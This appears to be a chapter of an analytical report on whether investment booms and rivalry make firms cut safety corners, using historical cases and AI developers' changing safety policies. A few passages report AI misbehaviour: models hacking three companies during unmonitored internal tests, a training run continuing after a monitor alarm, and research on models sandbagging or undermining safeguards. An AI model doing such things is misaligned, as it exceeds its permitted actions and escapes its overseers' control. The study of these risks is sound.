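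Workplace injuries are also common enough for managers to notice that something is wrong. The average mine in Charles and colleagues' data had nearly two every quarter, whereas an AI developer might have no accidents to alert it before a catastrophe. It is also unclear whether a change of about 10 percent in common injuries implies a similar change in the risk of rare disasters. In Rose's data, the link with profits looked stronger for fatal accidents than for all accidents, but the estimate for fatal accidents was much less precise because an airline had one only about every six years.

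## What past technology and investment booms show

Booms in new technologies are rare, so researchers have few to compare. They have studied the American stock market boom of the late 1990s most closely. Hundreds of internet and telecommunications companies went public, and some of the companies that boomed in those years had falsified their accounts. Lying to investors is a different offense from endangering the public, but these studies show how companies behave when outside investors are eager to fund almost any company, which the research on mines and airlines could not show.

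### When lying to investors pays

*Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) models managers seeking funding for firms that are either good or bad. Each manager knows which kind of firm they have, but an investor sees only a public financial report, which tends to look better for good firms. The investor can fund the firm, turn it down or pay for an investigation that reveals whether it is good. The manager of a bad firm can falsify the report. Doing so takes effort and risks punishment, and it makes a favorable report more likely but not certain.

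Managers have the most reason to falsify a firm's report when the market is between a slump and an extreme boom. A false report helps only if investors would fund a firm with a good report without investigating it, but might not do so for a firm with a poor one. In a slump, investors investigate or reject every firm, and in an extreme enough boom they fund every firm whatever its report looks like.

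Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor gains $10 million from a good firm and loses $10 million on a bad one, and that an investigation costs $2 million. A good firm's report looks good 80 percent of the time. A bad firm's looks good 30 percent of the time, or 60 percent if the manager falsifies it. If lying costs managers little compared with what they gain from getting the money, the model gives these results:

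| Share of firms that investors think are good | What investors do | Bad firms that lie |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Fund no firm without investigating it | None |
| 60 to 75% | Fund some firms with good reports unchecked | Some, and more as optimism grows |
| 75 to 89% | Fund all firms with good reports unchecked, but none with poor reports | All |
| 89 to 93% | Also fund some firms with poor reports unchecked | Some, and fewer as optimism grows |
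| Above 93% | Fund every firm unchecked | None |

Lying is most common when about 75 percent of firms are good, because one firm in four is then bad and every bad firm lies. Times are good at that point, since the average firm is worth funding whenever more than half are good.

Cheaper investigations can lead to more fraud. If the cost of an investigation falls from $2 million to $1 million, firms lie when investors think that between 77 and 97 percent of firms are good, a higher range than before. At 94 percent, for example, bad firms go from never lying to always lying. The lower cost makes it worthwhile for investors to investigate firms with poor reports, so bad firms lie to avoid investigation. More informative public reports can also increase fraud, because investors rely on them more. Povel and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules reliably reduce fraud only if they make it harder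 to lie.

The model also explains why so much fraud comes to light after a boom ends. Suppose investors and managers still think that 85 percent of firms are good when the true figure has dropped to 60 percent. Every bad firm lies, as it would have before, but 40 percent of firms are now bad instead of the expected 15 percent. Investors then discover far more fraud than they anticipated, even though nobody behaved irrationally.

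### Telecoms and dot-coms

The 1990s fit this pattern. Investors were optimistic about telecommunications but still read the accounts, and the industry produced several of the era's famous frauds, including those at WorldCom, Qwest and Global Crossing. Investors were even more optimistic about internet companies, where investigators uncovered little false reporting. "If investors are really optimistic, there's no need to commit fraud," Winton said in Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013). Many internet companies went public without hiding that they had no revenue and often no business plan.

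In *Corporate fraud and business conditions*, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) tested the model on American companies that filed to go public between 1995 and 2005. Companies were more likely to commit fraud when investors were more optimistic about their industry, but less likely when investors were extremely optimistic. Two things that changed with investors' beliefs seemed to produce this pattern: how closely investors monitored companies and how much executives' pay depended on short-term results.

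Venture capitalists did not reliably prevent fraud. In a draft paper on listings from 1995 to 2002, Wang and colleagues (2008) found that venture capital backing was associated with less fraud when investors expected little of an industry and more fraud when they expected a lot. Venture capitalists apparently checked companies to find good investments, so they checked less when they were already confident. The banks that sold the shares seemed to care more than venture capitalists about preventing fraud, because their reputations depended on it.

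All this research is limited because it can count only the frauds that came to light. Winton thinks closer scrutiny of telecom companies helped to expose their frauds, so some internet companies may have lied without being caught. Fang, Li and colleagues argue that when regulators concentrate on certain firms, others become more willing to commit fraud, and that this helps to cause waves of fraud.

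Rivalry may also contribute to false reporting. Wang and Winton (2021), in *Industry informational interactions and corporate fraud*, found more of it where companies judged their managers against competitors. Managers judged this way can lose out even in a good year if a rival reports a better one.

The honesty of the dot-coms offers limited reassurance about safety. If investors would fund a developer whatever its safety tests showed, they give it no reason to fake the results or to run the tests at all. Very easy money can therefore reduce both lying and care. When investors start to ask about safety without checking the answers, a developer gains a reason to exaggerate.

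### Lenders who sold their loans

The American housing boom of the 2000s is a more direct test of carelessness. Subprime lending, meaning expensive loans to riskier borrowers, grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005. Lenders increasingly sold these loans, and financial firms bundled them into securities for investors (securitization). The share of subprime lending that ended up in securities rose from less than 30 percent in 1995 to more than 80 percent in 2006. A lender that sells a loan passes on most of the risk of losing money if the borrower stops paying, so it has less reason to find out whether the borrower has a steady job.

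In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) looked for this effect around a credit score of 620. American scores mostly run from 500 to 800, and as a rule of thumb, investors were reluctant to buy loans to people who scored below 620. A borrower with 621 is almost identical to one with 619, but a lender could sell the 621 borrower's loan more easily.

Keys and colleagues studied more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little paperwork, investors had bought more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often within two years, even though they should have been slightly safer. The difference was 10 to 25 percent of the average default rate of 5 percent, or roughly half a percentage point to one point. Loans with full paperwork had a similar cutoff at 600 but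 no jump in defaults. That makes sense if lenders had stopped collecting information that doesn't appear on forms.

*Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011) explains the jump differently. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage buyers, required lenders to examine applicants more closely if their credit scores fell below certain cutoffs, and lenders built those cutoffs into their software. Lenders then screened applicants above 620 less carefully, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. Keys and colleagues' main data contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it couldn't show whether the share sold changed at 620. In data that included loans lenders kept, Bubb and Kaufman found jumps in lending and defaults at both 620 and 660, but no jump in the share sold.

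Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private firms would buy. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, because at least 18 percent of the ordinary-sized loans in their 2003 to 2007 sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults, without a jump in sales, among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy.

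The two sides also disagree about a natural experiment. New Jersey and Georgia passed laws against predatory lending that made loans harder to sell, and later reversed them. Keys and colleagues found that the difference in defaults at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned after they were reversed. But the laws also banned some risky loans, which could have reduced defaults directly. Bubb and Kaufman also found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

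Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case about the cutoff. If lenders sold the same share of loans on both sides of it, selling can't easily explain the difference in defaults. The broader claim still has support, though in a narrower form. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data that included loans banks had kept, and again concluded that securitization weakened screening of subprime borrowers with little paperwork. They also found that the danger may be smaller where lenders collect more information that can be checked and someone monitors them. Bubb and Kaufman likewise think that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac controlled how lenders screened borrowers. Both sides therefore agree that a powerful buyer can make sellers take some care, even during a boom.

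### Reactors for less than they cost

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a nuclear power plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price low enough to compete with coal. Its rival Westinghouse offered similar deals. Both companies lost heavily on these early plants, which they saw as the way into an enormous future market. The strategy worked, and utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967.

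The manufacturers made electricity cheaper by making reactors bigger. The largest American plants running in the early 1960s produced about 200 megawatts, and by the end of the decade utilities were ordering plants five times that size, before anyone had much experience with the sizes in between. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010), by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission historians J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, reports that the government's licensing and inspection work consequently grew by about 600 percent from 1965 to 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent.

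An important safeguard became less dependable, though nobody deliberately removed any. Regulators had counted on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold in radioactive material even if everything else failed. In 1967 a government-appointed task force acknowledged that in a large reactor a melted core might break through. It judged such an accident very unlikely because emergency cooling water should keep the core from melting. In small-scale tests a few years later, much of that water failed to reach the core. Regulators held long public hearings and tightened their cooling rules in 1973, after utilities had ordered scores of plants.

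The reactor boom is the strongest of the three cases for the gold-rush argument, because orders clearly grew faster than the knowledge needed to judge the risk. The role of rivalry is harder to establish, since a sole reactor maker competing with coal would also have wanted bigger reactors. When the core of a reactor from this boom partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment held. The emergency cooling also came on, but operators misunderstood their instruments and cut it back. The presidential commission on the accident mainly blamed training, procedures and attitudes.

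### Uber's test car

Driverless taxis could remove the largest cost of a ride, the driver. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told Business Insider in 2016 that the company would be finished if someone else launched a much cheaper driverless service first. Google's sister company Waymo was ahead of Uber, and General Motors was testing cars through its subsidiary Cruise.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object or a bicyclist, and it never predicted her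 path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only soften a crash it couldn't avoid, and left that braking to the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The operator looked up about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking when its software was driving, without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The company could review video of its operators but rarely did. After the crash it restored the second operator and the Volvo's braking, so it could have kept both.

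The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with weak oversight by Arizona and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It did not mention competition or the value of the market in its statement of causes. Uber may have removed the second operator to test more cars sooner, to save wages, or because a new tablet display had made the job easier, and these motives would support different explanations. Cruise was in the same race but, as Fortune noted, kept two people in its cars, so competition alone didn't force companies to use only one.

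### Boeing's best-selling plane

The 737 MAX was an update of a plane that regulators had first certified in 1967, so its market was not new. But it faced a close rival in the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's competing plane, which Airbus launched in December 2010. The next summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing decided to fit new engines to the 737 instead of designing a new plane. In November 2011 the Indonesian airline Lion Air signed a $22 billion order for 230 Boeing 737s, 201 of them the new model. It was then the largest order in Boeing's history.

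The larger engines made the plane less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle of its wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed. Less than five months later, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

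Boeing had also tried hard to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if regulators required that training, and it removed references to MCAS from the material pilots received. This is the clearest commercial motive in any of the three cases, since easy training was one of Boeing's selling points against Airbus.

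The House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX blamed faulty technical assumptions, poor management and weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Production pressures came first among its five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane's certification had followed the rules. The committee also recorded bad luck and errors elsewhere. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit knew which switches to use. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of them.

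Boeing is an awkward case for the view that a valuable business makes a firm careful. It had one of the most valuable franchises in the world, and after the crashes regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Its managers may not have known what they were risking, since the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. But ignorance is a weaker explanation after the first crash, when an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying and Boeing kept building them.

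### Disasters make a biased sample

People know about these three cases because something went wrong, or nearly did. That makes them weak evidence about what causes disasters, even when the inquiry was careful. Suppose that 1,000 projects face a close rival and a tight deadline, that 100 face neither, and that 1 percent of each group end in disaster. Ten of the 11 disasters will come from hurried projects, and an investigator will find anxious memos about the schedule in all ten, even though hurry made no difference to the disaster rate. To detect an effect, a researcher would have to look for the same memos in the 990 hurried projects that ended well, which congressional inquiries don't examine.

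Accident totals can also mislead. As with the metal mines, accidents may rise during a boom because there are more reactors or test cars, not because each one is more dangerous. If nobody has become more careless, the rise calls for a different remedy.

Booms that end well get much less attention. In 2020 drug companies raced to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. The prize was huge, as Pfizer sold about $37 billion worth in 2021, and the race was close, with Pfizer and Moderna announcing their main results a week apart. But each company tested its vaccine on at least 30,000 volunteers, and the FDA told all developers to follow at least half their volunteers for two months after the last dose before applying for authorization. Serious side effects proved rare. This fits the view that a common rule matters more than the size of the prize. It is no better a test than the Boeing case, though, because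 anyone who cites it has chosen it for its good outcome.

Comparing companies within a case, such as Uber and Cruise, is more useful than the case history alone. Such comparisons cover few companies, but they include one that faced similar temptations and behaved differently.

### The Ford Pinto

Writers on AI risk often cite the Ford Pinto as proof that a company will knowingly trade lives for profit. Ford introduced this small, cheap car in 1970 to compete with Volkswagen and Japanese imports. Its fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones published "Pinto Madness," which accused Ford of rushing the car into production and estimated that such fires had killed 500 to 900 people. The article also publicized a Ford memo that compared the cost of an $11-per-vehicle safety improvement with the value of preventing deaths and injuries.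 The estimated cost was $137 million and the estimated benefit was $49.5 million, with each life valued at $200,000.

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz showed that much of this story was wrong. Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators, who were considering a rule about fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The memo covered 12.5 million vehicles from all manufacturers, several times the number of Pintos Ford ever built, and the $200,000 came from the regulators' estimate. The regulators had counted 27 deaths in Pinto rear-end fires, not hundreds. The car's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars of the time, several of which also had the tank behind the rear axle.

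Schwartz didn't clear Ford completely. The Pinto did worse than average in the kind of accident that made it notorious, and Ford had passed over inexpensive changes that would have made the tank safer. That is a serious charge, but it doesn't show that competition was responsible, because Ford would have saved the same few dollars on each car even if Volkswagen had never sold a Beetle in America.

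## Whether AI developers have loosened safety practice under commercial pressure

Ford's memo became famous because people read a motive into it that wasn't there. That mistake is easier to avoid with AI developers, because they publish many of their safety rules and often explain why they change them. But a company may not give its real reason, so its explanations need checking against how it tests its models and what its former employees say.

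### OpenAI's Charter and its investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In its 2018 Charter, it said it was concerned about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This would typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

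The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but its promise to help a careful rival is easy to avoid. OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, and it also wrote in the Charter that it must stay "on the cutting edge" of AI to have any influence.

Emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its founders were thinking about rivals from the start. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." The emails show a motive for racing, but they aren't evidence of a lapse in safety because they discuss who should build AI, not how long to test it.

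In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns, at first at 100 times what they put in. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that without a cap it might be "incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and release something catastrophic. OpenAI therefore once accepted the argument that very large potential profits are dangerous.

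OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In May, Altman had told staff that the cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. Investors were also pressing for the change. Under its agreement with OpenAI, SoftBank would invest at least $10 billion less if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year.

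An earlier version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, argued that Altman had described OpenAI's safeguards to Congress in 2023 as important to its mission, and that OpenAI hadn't adequately explained why they had become obstacles a year later. OpenAI then dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Under the final terms, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release.

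OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case of investors getting a safeguard removed. But the safeguard was a limit on profit, and nothing in the new structure requires less testing. Coinlive reports that OpenAI also left the word "safely" out of the mission statement in its 2024 tax filing, a smaller change that doesn't require less testing either.

### If a rival is careless

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a new provision in April of that year. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change its own requirements. It would first have to:

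- confirm that the risks had really changed
- say publicly that it was making an adjustment
- judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective."

The provision has a rationale unrelated to profit. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But the provision also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 20 percent, OpenAI could drop to 50 percent and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met that condition.

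OpenAI also moved the risk of AI persuading or manipulating people from the framework to its other policies. Fortune (2025) described this as replacing mandatory tests for disinformation with voluntary ones. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risks a subject for research. It attributed the changes to new criteria, such as whether a harm is measurable and irreversible, rather than to competition.

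In the update, OpenAI also promised reports on its safeguards as well as on its models' abilities, and began studying whether models might deliberately underperform in tests or undermine the safeguards around them. It expanded its automated tests because it was improving its models more often.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it lacked them. On February 24, 2026, it dropped that commitment with its board's unanimous approval. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company "didn't really feel" that it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

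Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem." If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen." Anthropic therefore loosened its promise because of competition it expected, not because it had already lost the lead by keeping the promise.

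In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. Those results could not show that the risk was low, but they did not prove that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards that future models might need were beyond any one company. The research organization RAND had judged that security against the most capable governments' top-priority hacking operations was "currently not possible."

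Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

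The old rules also discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They thought it was better to drop the promise to pause openly than to keep it and evade it.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, but weakened its promises about future ones. For example, it now recommends that the whole industry protect models against theft by hostile governments, but no longer promises to achieve this alone. In exchange, it promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including those it uses internally if they pose significant extra risk. The reports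 need outside review only in certain circumstances.

An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic would still delay a model powerful enough to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads all its competitors | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
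| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. Anthropic has now written something similar into its policy. It promises to wait for a strong safety case if it has a clear lead, but makes no such promise if the race is close, which comes close to describing how rivalry leads a developer to cut corners. This is the best documentary evidence that competition affects a developer's safety rules, although the policy describes what Anthropic would do in the future and doesn't show that it has skipped a test.

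Anthropic had also relaxed some rules earlier. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent tests were crowding out more thorough ones. On May 14, 2025 it narrowed the rule in its security standard on protecting models from theft by its own employees. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said it made the change because the few employees able to steal a model didn't add much risk. The timing is the only evidence that it changed the rule because it was about to break it.

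### Less time for testing

Before OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it learned of a breach of the company's procedure for approving releases, according to an article in The Atlantic summarized in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. Altman returned within days. The Atlantic article, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, describes him as apparently trying to get around safety processes "for expediency," which could mean he was rushing to beat a competitor or was just impatient.

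In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees later told the Washington Post that the safety team had to finish its tests in a single week. One said that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some people had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One tester of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and another said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources attributed the shorter testing to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. The Decoder noted that OpenAI released its updated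 Preparedness Framework shortly after these reports.

Shorter tests may partly reflect more frequent releases. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after six months of testing, and now releases a small improvement every month after two weeks of testing. It still tests for 24 weeks a year, almost as long as before, and faults found in one version help it test the next. But if a dangerous ability takes two months of testing to find, a two-week test will miss it before every release. Automation helps only if it finds the same faults faster. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the press reports compare what the old and new tests found.

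Late safety reports are also hard to interpret. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental. OpenAI took about as long to publish a report for its Deep Research tool, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it didn't consider one of its most advanced models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report more than a month later. The companies may have finished their tests on time and only been slow to write up the results. Outsiders couldn't tell, and for several weeks they couldn't check whether a model already in wide use was safe.

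Even a prompt report may leave out the riskiest uses of a model. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, criticized the companies for running powerful models internally without key safeguards. Anthropic admitted that its models had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. These cases show that carefully tested public releases are only part of the risk. They don't show that the companies were hasty, since a developer might switch safeguards off to learn the most that a model can do.

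### What independent ratings show

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, has published four sets of grades for AI companies since 2024. A panel of outside experts assigns the grades, and the institute converts them into scores in which a B is 3 and a C is 2.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
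| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

In the first edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or worse, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. The three leaders' scores then rose through 2025 and slipped slightly in 2026. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in the latest edition, but its score changed by only 0.03 points.

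The scores don't show a collapse in safety practice. They also can't show that practice improved between 2024 and 2025, because the institute changed its questions, its panel and the companies it covered, and more companies answered its survey in later editions. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores combine technical tests with governance and openness, and don't certify that any particular model is safe. A company can therefore raise its score by publishing more about the same tests.

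The reviewers' comments in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) are harsher than the trend in its scores. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Six of the nine companies failed on "existential safety," which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control.

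Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that several of the seven reviewers are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, a French developer that came last, objected that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and inspect. Mistral was one of four companies that didn't answer the survey, which may have lost it some points for openness. But the finding about pledges is easy to check, at least for Anthropic, because it has published both versions of its policy.

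### People who quit

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported that the team never got close to that and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI broke up the team, which Lawfare called "very bad news" because OpenAI kept saying that the technology was dangerous.

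Leike's account is the most useful of those from people who resigned because it concerns a specific resource. Either a large prize or strong rivalry could explain why his team apparently lost a contest for chips. The loss doesn't fit the hope that plentiful money alone protects safety work, because OpenAI was raising billions of dollars at the time. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but Fortune's report also relied on other people.

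In January 2025, Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, warned that the faster the AI industry raced, the less likely anyone was to learn to align AI in time (Fortune, 2025). His warning would apply even if every company followed its own rules.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure, though he didn't say it was fake. He also thought researchers carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

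Coxon had worked at Anthropic for at most a few months and wasn't on its safety staff, but several colleagues supported his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) collected the companies' responses. Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," and OpenAI declined to comment to several news outlets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," but rejected a halt to training.

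According to Coxon, people at Anthropic are "locked in a race to get there first" because they don't trust anyone else to act responsibly. Wanting to get there first is not necessarily a commercial motive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seemed to share some of Coxon's concern about speed. According to Axios, he wrote that month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

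David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI looks for problems after release and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that those failures get bigger as models become more capable. He also described a training run that continued for two and a half hours after a monitor raised an alarm, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay.

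*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that Robinson thought sprinting from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson also blamed Silicon Valley's confidence that it can fix any problem later, and said he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping planes or nuclear reactors safe. If he is right about that confidence, OpenAI might be careless even without competitors.

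People who quit, like famous disasters, are a biased sample. Those who think their company is careful mostly stay and don't write about it. But people who stay may also keep quiet out of fear. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time Robinson left, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, replied that they had followed the working norms of the time and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Such fear would hide evidence of loosened practice, whoever is right about the dismissals.

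### Stated reasons and suspicious timing

The changes differ in how strongly the evidence links them to commercial pressure.

| Change | Reason the company gave | Evidence of commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns | The cap no longer suited a field with many strong companies | Stated, and investors made money conditional on restructuring |
| OpenAI allowed itself to respond to a rival's weak safeguards | A rival might change the overall risk | Rivalry stated, profit not mentioned |
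| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Rivals, unclear tests, little government action, safeguards beyond one company | Rivalry stated, profit not mentioned |
| OpenAI shortened its tests | Automation | Anonymous sources blame competition |
| OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework | New criteria for severe risks | Timing only |
| Anthropic relaxed its rule on theft by employees | Small extra risk | Timing only |
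| Companies published safety reports late | Experimental or less advanced models | Timing only |

The companies' own documents support the argument about rivalry much better than the argument about the size of the prize. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wrote that it loosened a safety rule to make more money. Rivalry may be the main cause, but a company that wanted more money would also prefer to blame its competitors, because that makes it sound like a victim of the race. The two motives are also hard to separate, since losing to a competitor would cost the company money.

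If rivals are the only obstacle to stronger safety practice, a company should still make the promises that competition doesn't prevent. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of safety staff, or require its board to approve the release of its most capable models. Neither step would slow the company much, but Anthropic didn't commit to them in its February policy. Williams and Freund also argued that if Anthropic believes only common rules can solve the problem, it should push harder for strong regulation. Anthropic had supported laws requiring companies to be open about their safety practices, but they thought its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning required. This is some evidence against the claim that rivals are the only obstacle, though the political climate was also difficult.

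Better knowledge explains some of the other changes. Anthropic's three-month testing schedule may have left too little time for thorough tests, and a safe company has to revise its rules as it learns more. But when tests turned out to be ambiguous, Anthropic became more cautious only with its current models, adding safeguards when it couldn't rule out danger, and gave the ambiguity as one reason to promise less for future models.

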